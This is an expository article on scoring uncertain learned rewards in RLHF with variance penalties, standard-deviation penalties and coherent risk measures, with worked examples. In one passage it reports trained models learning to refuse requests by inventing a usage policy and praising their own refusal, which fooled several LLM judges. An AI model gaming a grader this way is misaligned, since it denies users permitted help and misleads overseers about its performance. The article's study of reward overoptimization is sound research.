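# Variance Penalties and Coherent Risk Measures for Acting under Reward Uncertainty

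## Why an uncertain reward has to be turned into one score

A variance penalty is a rule for choosing between options of uncertain value. It scores each option by the average of its possible values minus a multiple of their variance, so if two options have the same average, the one with lower variance scores higher. Investors have used such rules since the 1950s. Coherent risk measures are a later family of rules from mathematical finance that satisfy a short list of consistency conditions, some of which the variance penalty violates. Both are now also used in machine learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a number called the reward. When people have to estimate the reward from data, the estimate can be wrong, so the designer has to decide how much the uncertainty should count against an option.

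### Learned rewards and how they fail

For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers or writing fair summaries, nobody can write down a formula for the reward, but people can usually tell which of two responses they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT, uses these comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences between pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores a response as a stand-in for the true reward. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. In this role, the language model is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

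The link between scores and preferences is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r is the score, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If one scores 1 higher, its chance is about 73 per cent, and if it scores 2 higher, about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

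Developers then optimise the policy against the reward model in one of two common ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Policy-gradient methods change the policy itself in many small steps that make high-scoring responses more probable.

Either method can overoptimize, meaning that the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first systematic measurement of the effect, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The paper also explains part of the effect with a toy case in which the score equals the true reward plus an independent error. Picking the highest score then selects for both high true reward and lucky error.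 If both are normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores 4 points above average has a true reward that is, on average, only 2 points above average. Gao and colleagues point out that this mechanism alone would never make the true reward fall. A fall requires differently distributed errors or a relationship between score and true reward that fails in some cases.

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, and as training changes the policy, its responses become unlike those in the set. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) treats this drift as inevitable. Optimisation therefore pushes the policy towards responses whose scores are least reliable. More data helps, but slowly. In the theoretical model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the attainable gain in true reward grows no faster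 than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, however far the policy moves.

The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the trained policy moves away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before the last stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reward for response y to prompt x becomes r(x, y) − τ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the trained and reference policies and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Making a response a hundred times more likely than before lowers its reward by about 4.6τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on. This protection is crude because the penalty depends only on how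 unusual a response is under the reference policy, while the reward model's uncertainty may be low for one unusual response and very high for another. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like stopping training early, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes omit it.

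The same difficulty arises outside language models in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from a fixed dataset of past actions and their results, without further trials. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this avoids trials that may be expensive, dangerous, slow or unethical, as in medicine or driving. A policy that departs from the recorded behaviour takes actions whose value the learner has to guess, and an optimiser will favour the actions with the most optimistic guesses. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this gap between the learned policy and the recorded one the key challenge of the field. The remedies it names either hold the policy close to the data, much as the KL penalty does, or estimate the uncertainty and take it into account.

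### From one reward to a distribution of rewards

Estimating reward uncertainty assumes that the data fit more than one reward function. The most common method is to train an ensemble of several models for the same task and use their disagreement as the estimate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with identical settings and varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The five models should give similar scores where the comparisons in the training data determine the score, but they may differ elsewhere.

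A Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible reward functions given the data, gives a similar result by calculation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes a version in which a language model turns the prompt and response into a vector z and the reward is a weighted sum θ·z. The method starts from a normal distribution over the weights θ and updates it on the comparisons. The result is an approximately normal distribution of weights, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of any response. The standard deviation is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H accumulates the differences between the responses that people compared. This standard deviation is small when z lies in directions that the comparisons covered well, and large otherwise. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty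 Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related formula, mainly to avoid holding several large reward models in memory.

When the posterior has no simple formula, one can draw samples from it. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) represents the posterior as N sampled reward functions, each with probability 1/N. Like an ensemble, these samples are a set of equally credible reward functions that give any one response a list of scores.

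Such a list can be a poor estimate of the uncertainty, because models that share an error do not disagree about it. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that the uncertainty of their ensembles was only weakly related to the actual errors. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), they attributed this partly to the similarity of members that all descend from one language model. Liu, Yu and colleagues found a case of shared error in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where they trained small language models against a judge, a second language model that grades responses. The trained models learned to refuse the request, make up a usage policy that forbids it, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This earned high marks from the judge used in training and from two other models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1,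 so disagreement among the three would have given little warning.

An optimiser cannot use a list of scores directly, even a good one. Best-of-n sampling has to pick one response, and a policy-gradient step needs one number per response to set how strongly to reinforce it. Lists have no natural order, so if one reward model scores response A above response B and another scores B above A, the scores alone do not determine which response to prefer. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) treat the reward of a response as a random variable and ask which single number should replace it in the training objective. That number is the risk-adjusted score. Coste and colleagues warn that the mean, the obvious candidate, offers no protection when one member of the ensemble scores a response far too high. They also tried the lowest score in the ensemble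 and the variance penalty, which are both more cautious.

### Three things that can be random

Before comparing rules that turn a distribution into one score, one has to specify which random quantity the distribution describes. Researchers apply the same formulas to quite different quantities, and an argument that is sound for one may not hold for another.

Reward uncertainty means not knowing which of several plausible reward functions is the true one. Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning took the reward function as known and dealt with chance in the environment, as Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) note in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. In their treatment of reward uncertainty, a policy has one expected return (total reward) under each reward function, and the risk lies in the spread of those returns. More data can reduce this uncertainty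 because it comes from a lack of knowledge, as the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains for such uncertainty in general.

The policy's sampling is random too, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed reward model and trains the policy to raise the average reward of the lowest-scoring fraction of its possible responses to a prompt. That average is a conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The bad cases here are responses that this reward model scores low, so the CVaR doesn't account for errors in the reward model itself.

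Finally there is chance in the environment: a wheel slips, a price moves. More data sharpens the estimate of the odds without removing the chance, and *SENTINEL* (2021) makes the same point about the randomness of the policy. For a language model writing text this source mostly drops out, because, as Hahami and colleagues observe, the next state follows from the chosen word with certainty. (A model that browses the web or runs experiments is another matter.)

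Suppose action A gives a reward of 0 or 10 on the toss of a fair coin, and every plausible model agrees on that. Action B gives 0 for certain under one model and 10 for certain under another, and the two models are equally credible. For someone acting once, the reward has mean 5 and variance 25 under either action. But A's expected reward is 5 under both models, while B's is 0 under one and 10 under the other, so the variance of the expected reward across models is 0 for A and 25 for B. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) bases its method on the choice between actual and expected returns. Applying a utility function to the actual return makes the policy cautious about chance, while applying it to the expected return under each model makes it cautious about not knowing which model is right.

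Over a hundred rounds, the payoffs from A average out near 5, but those from B do not average out, because the same model is true in every round. Reward uncertainty behaves like B because a reward model that overrates some kind of response will overrate it every time. Investors usually reduce risk by spreading a stake over many independent bets, but that does not remove this repeated error.

### Three responses and ten reward models

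Higher is better, for single rewards and for risk-adjusted scores alike. Much of the finance literature counts losses instead, so its formulas need a change of sign. For a response with scores r₁, …, r_K from K equally credible reward models, the three basic quantities are

mean m = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

variance v = ((r₁ − m)² + … + (r_K − m)²) / K

standard deviation s = √v.

Coste and colleagues calculate the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by K. *RewardUQ* divides by K − 1, the standard correction for estimating the variance of a larger population from a sample of K models. If the K models are the whole set of possibilities, each with probability 1/K, the right divisor is K.

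Suppose, then, that ten equally credible reward models score three responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 from all ten | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upside | 1 from nine, 11 from one | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Downside | 3 from nine, −7 from one | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Upside has a mean of (9 × 1 + 11)/10 = 2. Nine of its scores are 1 below the mean and one is 9 above, so its variance is (9 × 1 + 81)/10 = 9. Downside has a mean of (9 × 3 − 7)/10 = 2. Nine of its scores are 1 above the mean and one is 9 below, so its variance is also 9.

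The example assumes that all ten models use the same zero point, which preference data do not guarantee. Adding 5 points to every score from one model would leave its predicted preferences unchanged but raise the variance of Safe from 0 to 2.25. Practitioners therefore align the scores. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training objective that centres them around zero, and Gao and colleagues shift each reward model so that the initial policy earns 0 on average.

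With the zero settled, subtracting each of Upside's scores from 4 gives Downside's scores, and the two have the same mean and variance. Few people would be indifferent between them, because Upside scores at least 1 whichever reward model is true, while Downside has a one in ten chance of scoring −7.

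## The variance penalty and the cases in which it is right

The variance penalty has a close relative that uses the standard deviation instead. For a response with mean m, variance v and standard deviation s, the two scores are

variance penalty = m − λv

standard-deviation penalty = m − ks.

The designer chooses λ or k, and a larger value makes the rule more cautious. With λ = 0.5 and k = 1, the three responses from the running example get these scores:

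| Response | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | Standard-deviation penalty, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upside | 2 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Downside | 2 | −2.5 | −1 |

Safe ranks first under both rules, and it would do so for any λ above 1/9 or any k above 1/3. Upside and Downside tie for every λ and k because they have the same mean and variance.

If rewards are in points, the standard deviation is also in points, but the variance is in squared points. Multiplying every reward by c therefore multiplies m and s by c but v by c², so the standard-deviation penalty keeps its ranking, while the variance penalty may not. Dividing all the scores in the example by 10 gives Safe 0.1 and gives Upside and Downside 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.155. Both now beat Safe, although the responses are unchanged. Raising λ to 5 restores the old order, while k can stay at 1.

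This is a minor problem with money, because everyone knows how many cents make a dollar, but a learned reward has no such fixed unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a score difference depends on both how much better one response is and how consistently people choose. Coste and colleagues flipped 25 per cent of the preference labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement among annotators. With those labels, a response that should win every comparison wins only 75 per cent of the recorded ones, and the best-fitting score difference is log 3, or about 1.1. With clean labels, the fitted difference would keep growing during training. A value of λ tuned for one reward model can therefore be far too large or too small for another. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling with λ = 0.5 and report that most reasonable values worked well, but this was within one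 experimental set-up.

### From portfolios to reward models

The variance penalty comes from *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), which treats expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. An investor who maximizes expected return alone puts all the money into the security with the highest expectation. Markowitz rejected that rule because it never favours a diversified portfolio over every undiversified one, and diversification is common and sensible. If two independent securities each have mean return 2 and variance 9, splitting the money equally between them keeps the mean at 2 but reduces the variance to 4.5. Diversification reduces variance less when returns move together, which is why a portfolio of sixty railway companies is poorly diversified.

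Markowitz looked for the efficient portfolios, those with the least variance for a given expected return or more, and left the choice among them to the investor. Subtracting λ times the variance from the expected return makes this choice in advance, because λ fixes how much extra expected return is needed to justify each extra unit of variance. An investor who cares only about mean and variance never accepts a fair bet, one with an expected gain of zero. Markowitz noted that someone who also cares about the third moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean, will accept some fair bets. (Upside's third moment is 72 and Downside's is −72.) He recommended the mean-variance rule as a "working maxim" for institutions that want to avoid gambling.

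Reinforcement learning researchers first used the variance penalty to make returns less erratic and later used it to handle ignorance. *MOPO* (model-based offline policy optimization, 2020) learns a model of the environment from a fixed dataset and trains a policy inside that model, replacing the reward r with r − λu, where u estimates how wrong the model may be. Like MOPO, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) uses the largest standard deviation across an ensemble for u. Although its coefficient is written λ, this penalty is closer to the standard-deviation penalty than to the variance penalty.

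Coste and colleagues cite MOPO as a forerunner of their variance penalty, which they call "uncertainty-weighted optimization". Later papers also use the rule. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) combines an uncertainty penalty with a kind of ensemble that needs less computing power because its members are small add-ons to a language model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses uncertainty-weighted optimization as a baseline.

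Markowitz's argument for the variance penalty applies poorly to best-of-n sampling, which selects a single response and so leaves nothing to diversify. Using the penalty there requires a different justification.

### Normally distributed rewards

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, assigns a utility to each outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility. A utility function that flattens as rewards rise makes the chooser averse to risk. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, work through the case u(r) = 1 − exp(−κr), where a larger κ means more aversion. If the reward is normally distributed, the expected utility is

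1 − exp(−κm + κ²v/2),

which is highest when m − κv/2 is highest. The variance penalty with λ = κ/2 then gives exactly the right ranking. Hahami and colleagues reach the same form by another route, with λ set by the coefficient of the KL penalty. For other increasing utility functions, normality still means that only the mean and the standard deviation matter, but the best trade-off between them need not be a fixed price per unit of variance.

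Linear reward models with a normal posterior over their weights satisfy the premise by construction. For ordinary ensembles, the evidence is indirect. Hahami and colleagues treat the practical success of uncertainty-weighted optimization as evidence that real ensembles are fairly symmetric with a single peak, but they also suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for errors in the uncertainty estimate. If so, the method's success is weaker evidence about the shape of the distribution.

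The normality assumption fails when the uncertainty is about which of two quite different things is true. Suppose a designer cannot tell whether users want short answers or thorough ones. The reward for a long answer has variance 1 in both cases, but its mean is 0 in the first and 10 in the second. If both cases are equally likely, the combined distribution has two separate peaks, a mean of 5 and a variance of 26, of which 25 comes from the gap between the two means. In finance, the economists Chipman and Baron defended normality against such mixtures on the grounds that a risk-averse investor always does better to split the money between two securities than to pick one at random, and so never needs to consider mixtures. But the designer did not choose to be unsure about users and cannot exclude the mixture. Johnstone and Lindley raise a similar doubt about shares, since so many unseen events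 affect a company that each share may already amount to a mixture.

When the distribution is far from normal, the penalty can give a score that makes no sense. Upside gets −2.5 in the table above, although no reward model scores it below 1. Hahami and colleagues warn that a strong variance penalty can push a score below the lowest in the ensemble, to a value that no reweighting of the members could produce.

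### Quadratic utility and Borch's paradox

If u(r) = 2ar − r², the expected utility of a reward with mean m and variance v is 2am − m² − v, whatever the distribution. Johnstone and Lindley explain that, without further restrictions, ranking by mean and variance requires a utility of this quadratic form. This is not quite the variance penalty, because the increase in mean needed to offset a unit of variance is about 1/(2(a − m)), which rises as the mean approaches a. A more serious problem is that the function peaks at r = a, so increasing the reward beyond a lowers utility.

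In the running example, a has to be at least 11 to keep Upside's score of 11 out of the falling part of the utility function. At a = 11, the expected utilities are 21 for Safe and 31 for each of the others, so Safe loses. Safe beats Upside only if a is below 6, and the utility function then ranks a reward of 11 below a reward of 1.

In 1969 the insurance theorist Karl Borch turned this kind of oddity into a general argument against mean–variance analysis. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate it with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and ticket B pays 45 or −5, also with equal probability. Their means are 10 and 20, and their variances are 225 and 625. The variance penalty at λ = 0.025 gives both tickets a score of 4.375, and the standard-deviation penalty at k = 1 gives both −5. But B is better, because the possible loss is the same and the possible win is larger.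 Borch showed how to build such a pair for any two different combinations of mean and variance that someone claims to value equally. He concluded that indifference curves in mean and variance cannot exist, and told his students that mean–variance analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

His conclusion was too strong. Baron replied in 1977 that indifference based on mean and variance alone implies quadratic utility, and that each of Borch's pairs then includes a payoff beyond the peak. For the two tickets the peak would be at 35, halfway between 25 and 45. If no option can pay more than a, the paradox disappears. It is not enough for the mean to stay below a, as Johnstone and Lindley stress: every possible payoff has to. Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat had suggested a different repair in 1969, which was to discard every option that another one stochastically dominates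 and only then compare means and variances. (One option dominates another in this sense if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding any given payoff, and a higher chance for some.)

Neither repair fits learned rewards easily. Optimisation searches for unusually high scores, so a ceiling on possible rewards would exclude many of the responses it finds. Filtering out dominated options works in best-of-n sampling, which produces a list of responses, but a policy-gradient step needs a number for each response as it is sampled. In the example, the filter would also discard Safe, which scores no higher than Upside under any of the ten reward models.

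### Small risks

A smooth utility function looks quadratic if one zooms in far enough. This is the idea behind the approximation of Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Start from a certain reward w, add a small uncertain amount h, and replace the utility function near w with its second-order Taylor expansion. The certain reward that is as good as the gamble is then approximately

w + E[h] − (A/2) Var(h), with A = −u″(w)/u′(w).

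A measures how sharply the utility function bends at w. The variance penalty with λ = A/2 is therefore a reasonable approximation for any smooth, increasing utility, whatever the distribution of h. *Robust Mean-Variance Approximations* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) proves a general version in which, when h is multiplied by t, the error shrinks faster than t² as t goes to zero.

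The variance penalty is a good approximation only when the standard deviation is small compared with 1/λ. Take the exponential utility from above with κ = 1, so that λ = 0.5, and a fair coin that pays t or −t. At t = 0.1 the exact value of the gamble is −0.00499 and the penalty gives −0.005. At t = 1 the exact value is −0.43 and the penalty gives −0.5. At t = 3 the exact value is −2.31, but the penalty gives −4.5, which is lower than the worst possible outcome. This is awkward for learned rewards, because optimisation favours the least reliable scores, so the approximation is worst where the penalty is most needed.

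In *Markowitz Revisited*, Markowitz (1976) defends mean–variance analysis on the ground that a function of mean and variance can often come close to the investor's expected utility. He remarks that if the analysis is inadequate, it "merely gives us the wrong answer at low cost". Whether the approximation is close for a reward model has to be tested, and it depends on how far the policy has moved.

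Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also treat people who dislike not knowing the right model more than they dislike chance. For one such theory of choice, which averages utility within each model and then applies a second risk-averse function across models, the approximate score is

m − (ρ/2) × (total variance) − ((η − ρ)/2) × (variance of the expected reward across models).

Here ρ measures aversion to chance and η measures aversion to uncertainty about the model. For the earlier pair of actions, both with mean 5 and total variance 25, the formula gives 5 − 12.5ρ for the coin toss and 5 − 12.5η for the action on whose value the models differ. If chance does not matter, ρ is 0 and only the disagreement between models is penalised, with λ = η/2. This is probably the best decision-theoretic reason for penalising reward uncertainty in particular, but this formula too is an approximation for small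 spreads.

### The standard deviation as a bound on error

A different argument needs no utility function. Suppose that the true reward of every option lies within ks of its estimated mean m, where s is that option's standard deviation. Then its true reward is at least m − ks, and one can choose the option with the highest such lower bound. The chosen option's true reward is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the best option's lower bound, which is at most 2ks below the best option's true reward, where s is now the best option's standard deviation. So the choice can fall short of the best option by at most this 2ks, however uncertain the bad options are.

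The guarantee in *MOPO* has the same structure. Under its assumptions, the learned policy does about as well as any policy that keeps to states where the model's estimated error is small. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) connects the argument to Bayesian statistics. If rewards and transitions are linear in known features of the state and action, the posterior standard deviation of an action's value matches a penalty with a proven guarantee.

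This argument supports the standard-deviation penalty, not the variance penalty. With λ = 0.5 and k = 1, the two subtract the same amount when s = 2. Below s = 2, the variance penalty subtracts less. At s = 0.1, for example, it subtracts 0.005, while the standard-deviation penalty subtracts 0.1. Above s = 2, the variance penalty subtracts more, without a corresponding gain in the guarantee.

The premise is hard to satisfy because the bounds must hold for all the options at once. Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. If the errors were independent and normal with standard deviation s, a single floor at k = 1 would fail about 16 per cent of the time, and k would have to be about 4.5 for all 12,500 floors to hold together with 95 per cent probability. The standard deviation must also track the error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based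 offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that MOPO's theory requires an upper bound on the model's error, while the algorithm uses heuristics based on an ensemble. Ensemble members can come to give similar predictions, so Yu and colleagues add a training term that pushes them apart. If all the reward models share an error, as the judges did with the invented usage policies, s stays small and the floor is far too high. Caution can also reduce performance. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments*, MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the dataset contains expert behaviour.

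The argument does change how one should read Upside's scores. If the ten reward models cover all the possibilities, Upside can never be worse than Safe, and rejecting it is a mistake. If they are ten rough measurements of an unknown quantity, nine scores of 1 and one of 11 suggest that the models are unreliable on this response, and its true reward could well be below 1. The 11 may come from a model that overestimates reward, as Coste and colleagues warn can happen. On that view a penalty on Upside is defensible, although it is still hard to explain why Upside should tie with Downside.

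### The engineering case for a single parameter

Industry still uses variance penalties, for reasons mostly unrelated to these arguments. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, want a policy whose total reward varies little between runs, for settings such as factories that need consistent output. They argue that practitioners can understand a single number that trades average performance against variability, and that variance matches what engineers already mean by process variability. CVaR concentrates on the worst cases, and the parameter of an exponential utility has no direct meaning in terms of variance.

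Earlier methods of this kind trained a second network to estimate the variance of returns. Panda and colleagues replace that network with statistical estimates that take less computation. One version keeps several copies of the table of action values, trains each on a random half of the experience, and penalises actions whose values differ between copies. Another measures how much the estimated values have fluctuated during training. In a case study on making high-temperature superconductors, the second version cut the standard deviation of returns by 63 per cent and variability in the critical current, the most current the material can carry without resistance, by 74 per cent.

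Both estimates measure uncertainty about an action's value more directly than they measure randomness in its returns, though noisy returns tend to produce noisy estimates. The proof that the method converges requires only that the penalty stay within limits, not that it equal the true variance, so the evidence that the method reduces variability comes from the experiments. They are good evidence for using the penalty in manufacturing, where a deviation in either direction can spoil a product, but a response is not worse for having a higher true reward than expected.

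## Coherence and the failure of monotonicity

The best-known case against variance penalties starts from general conditions that a measure of risk should meet. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) stated four such properties and called a measure with all four coherent. They then checked the methods that exchanges and regulators were using against these properties. Their measure is of risk, so lower is better. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) restates the properties for a "risk-adjusted value", where higher is better, which suits rewards.

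### The four axioms in terms of rewards

Let X be the list of scores that K reward models give to one response, let Y be the list for another response, and let S be the rule that condenses a list into a risk-adjusted score. The axioms are

monotonicity: if X ≥ Y under every model, then S(X) ≥ S(Y)

translation invariance: S(X + a) = S(X) + a for any constant a

positive homogeneity: S(cX) = cS(X) for any c ≥ 0

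superadditivity: S(X + Y) ≥ S(X) + S(Y).

Superadditivity is the original subadditivity axiom with the sign changed. In terms of risk, it means that the combined risk of two positions is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Monotonicity is the least controversial of the four axioms. If one response is at least as good as another whichever reward model is true, even a very cautious designer has no reason to prefer the other. Yet in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) finds that some "seemingly innocent strategies" in common use violate it. The axiom does assume that the models cover all the possibilities.

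Bank regulation provides the original reason for translation invariance. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, define the risk of a position as the money a bank must add to make it acceptable, so adding one euro in cash has to lower the risk by exactly one euro. This argument does not apply to responses, but the axiom is still desirable for them because preference data fix only score differences, so a ranking should not change when every score rises by 5.

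For learned rewards the axiom is too weak, because each reward model has its own arbitrary zero. Suppose two models give response A the scores 0 and 3, and give response B the scores 1 and 1. The worst-case rule satisfies all four axioms and prefers B. If we shift the first model's zero by adding 5 to both of its scores, A has 5 and 3, B has 6 and 1, and the rule prefers A. Coherent rules therefore need aligned scores as much as the variance penalty does.

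Positive homogeneity has long had critics. If c is the size of a holding, the axiom implies that a position acceptable at one size is acceptable at any size, which Föllmer and Weber find questionable. They work mainly with convex risk measures, which replace homogeneity and subadditivity with the weaker condition that the risk of a blend of two positions is at most the same blend of their risks. The axiom is hard to reject if c only changes the units, say from euros to cents. Learned rewards have no fixed unit, so they are closer to this case.

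The practical gain from homogeneity is modest, though. When a designer trains with a KL penalty of strength τ, multiplying all rewards by c changes the resulting policy unless τ is also multiplied by c. With a homogeneous rule, the designer has to adjust only τ, while a variance penalty also requires dividing λ by c.

Superadditivity expresses the idea that diversification should not hurt. Rockafellar adds that without such a condition an investor could appear to gain by cutting a portfolio into ever smaller pieces. The axiom matters little in best-of-n sampling, which leaves nothing to diversify. It matters more for a policy that gives different responses on different occasions. Suppose one response gets 0 and 4 from two models and another gets 4 and 0. A policy that gives each response half the time has an expected reward of 2 under both models, so its expected reward is no longer uncertain.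 A rule can score the policy higher for this only if it evaluates the policy as a whole.

### Coherent scores as worst cases over weights

A theorem from the same line of work describes all the coherent rules at once. With K reward models, S is coherent exactly when there is a set W of weight lists such that

S(X) = the minimum, over all w in W, of w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K,

where no weight is negative and the weights in each list sum to 1. This is the dual form of the rule. Each weight list is an opinion about how probable the different reward models are. To score a response, one calculates its expected reward under every opinion in W and keeps the lowest result. Artzner and colleagues call these opinions "test probabilities".

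If W contains only the list of equal weights, the score is the mean. If W contains every possible list, the score is the worst case, because one of the lists puts all its weight on the lowest-scoring model. CVaR lies between the two by limiting how much weight any one model can get.

Rules of this form are coherent, which is fairly easy to show. Because no weight is negative, raising a score cannot lower any of the averages, so the rule is monotone. Because the weights sum to 1, adding a to every score adds a to every average. Multiplying the scores by c multiplies every average by c. Superadditivity holds because the rule can use different worst-case opinions for X and Y when it scores them separately, but must use a single opinion for X + Y. The harder half of the theorem is that no other rule satisfies all four axioms.

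Rockafellar also describes rules that drop homogeneity but keep the condition on blends. These rules have nearly the same form, but they add a number to each opinion's average before taking the minimum. The number is high for implausible opinions, so they rarely determine the score.

Economists had already derived a similar formula from how people choose. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment with two urns of 100 balls. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds black and red balls in an unknown proportion. People who can win $100 by betting on a colour are usually indifferent between black and red within each urn, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion. No single probability fits this pattern, because indifference within the unknown urn implies a probability of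 one half, which would make the two urns equally attractive.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose instead that the person considers several probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected utility. If the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, a bet on either colour counts as a 40 per cent chance of winning. They prove that this rule, which they call maxmin expected utility, follows from a short list of axioms that includes monotonicity and uncertainty aversion. Uncertainty aversion requires that mixing two equally good options never makes the person worse off. For example, choosing the colour by a coin toss gives a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contains. If utility equals the reward, maxmin expected utility is a coherent score.

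An ensemble is much like the unknown urn. Ten reward models trained with different random seeds have no measured probabilities, so giving each a weight of one tenth is only a convention. This is a reason, independent of capital requirements, to use a set of possible weightings instead of a single one.

### Which axioms the two penalties satisfy

The standard-deviation penalty, m − ks, satisfies three of the four axioms and fails only monotonicity. Adding a constant to the scores raises m and does not affect s, and a change of units rescales m and s together. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, which gives superadditivity. According to Rockafellar, the penalty's failure of monotonicity was one of the main examples Artzner and colleagues had in mind when they developed the idea of coherence, because the formula is so central to classical finance.

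The variance penalty, m − λv, satisfies only translation invariance. Its dependence on the units of the reward means that it is not homogeneous. Nor is it superadditive, since

S(X + Y) = S(X) + S(Y) − 2λ Cov(X, Y),

and the covariance is positive whenever the same models tend to overrate or underrate both responses. Take an answer in two parts, each with Downside's scores, and let λ = 0.5. Scored separately, the parts get −2.5 each, or −5 together. Scored as a whole, the answer has mean 4 and variance 36 and gets −14. Cutting a doubtful answer into pieces would reduce its penalty, much as Rockafellar warns for portfolios. With learned rewards, positive covariance is probably the normal case because a reward model tends to repeat its errors.

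The variance penalty satisfies the weaker condition on blends because variance is a convex function of the scores. So under the standard that Föllmer and Weber prefer, too, it fails only monotonicity.

### A better score that lowers the total

In the running example, Safe gets 1 from all ten reward models, while Upside gets 1 from nine and 11 from the tenth. Upside never scores below Safe, yet it ranks lower under both penalties. We can see where this goes wrong by starting with Safe and raising only the tenth model's score.

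| Tenth model's score | Mean | Variance | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | Standard-deviation penalty, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Safe) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.11 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 0.78 |
| 3.22 | 1.22 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 11 (Upside) | 2 | 9 | −2.5 | −1 |
| 21 | 3 | 36 | −15 | −3 |

The variance penalty rises slightly at first, peaks when the tenth score is about 2.11, and then falls faster and faster. The general condition follows from a short calculation. Raising model i's score by a small amount ε raises the mean by ε/K and the variance by 2(rᵢ − m)ε/K. The penalised total therefore changes by

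(ε/K) × [1 − 2λ(rᵢ − m)],

which is negative once rᵢ exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.5 this threshold is one point. One point is a modest gap on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the failure does not need extreme disagreement.

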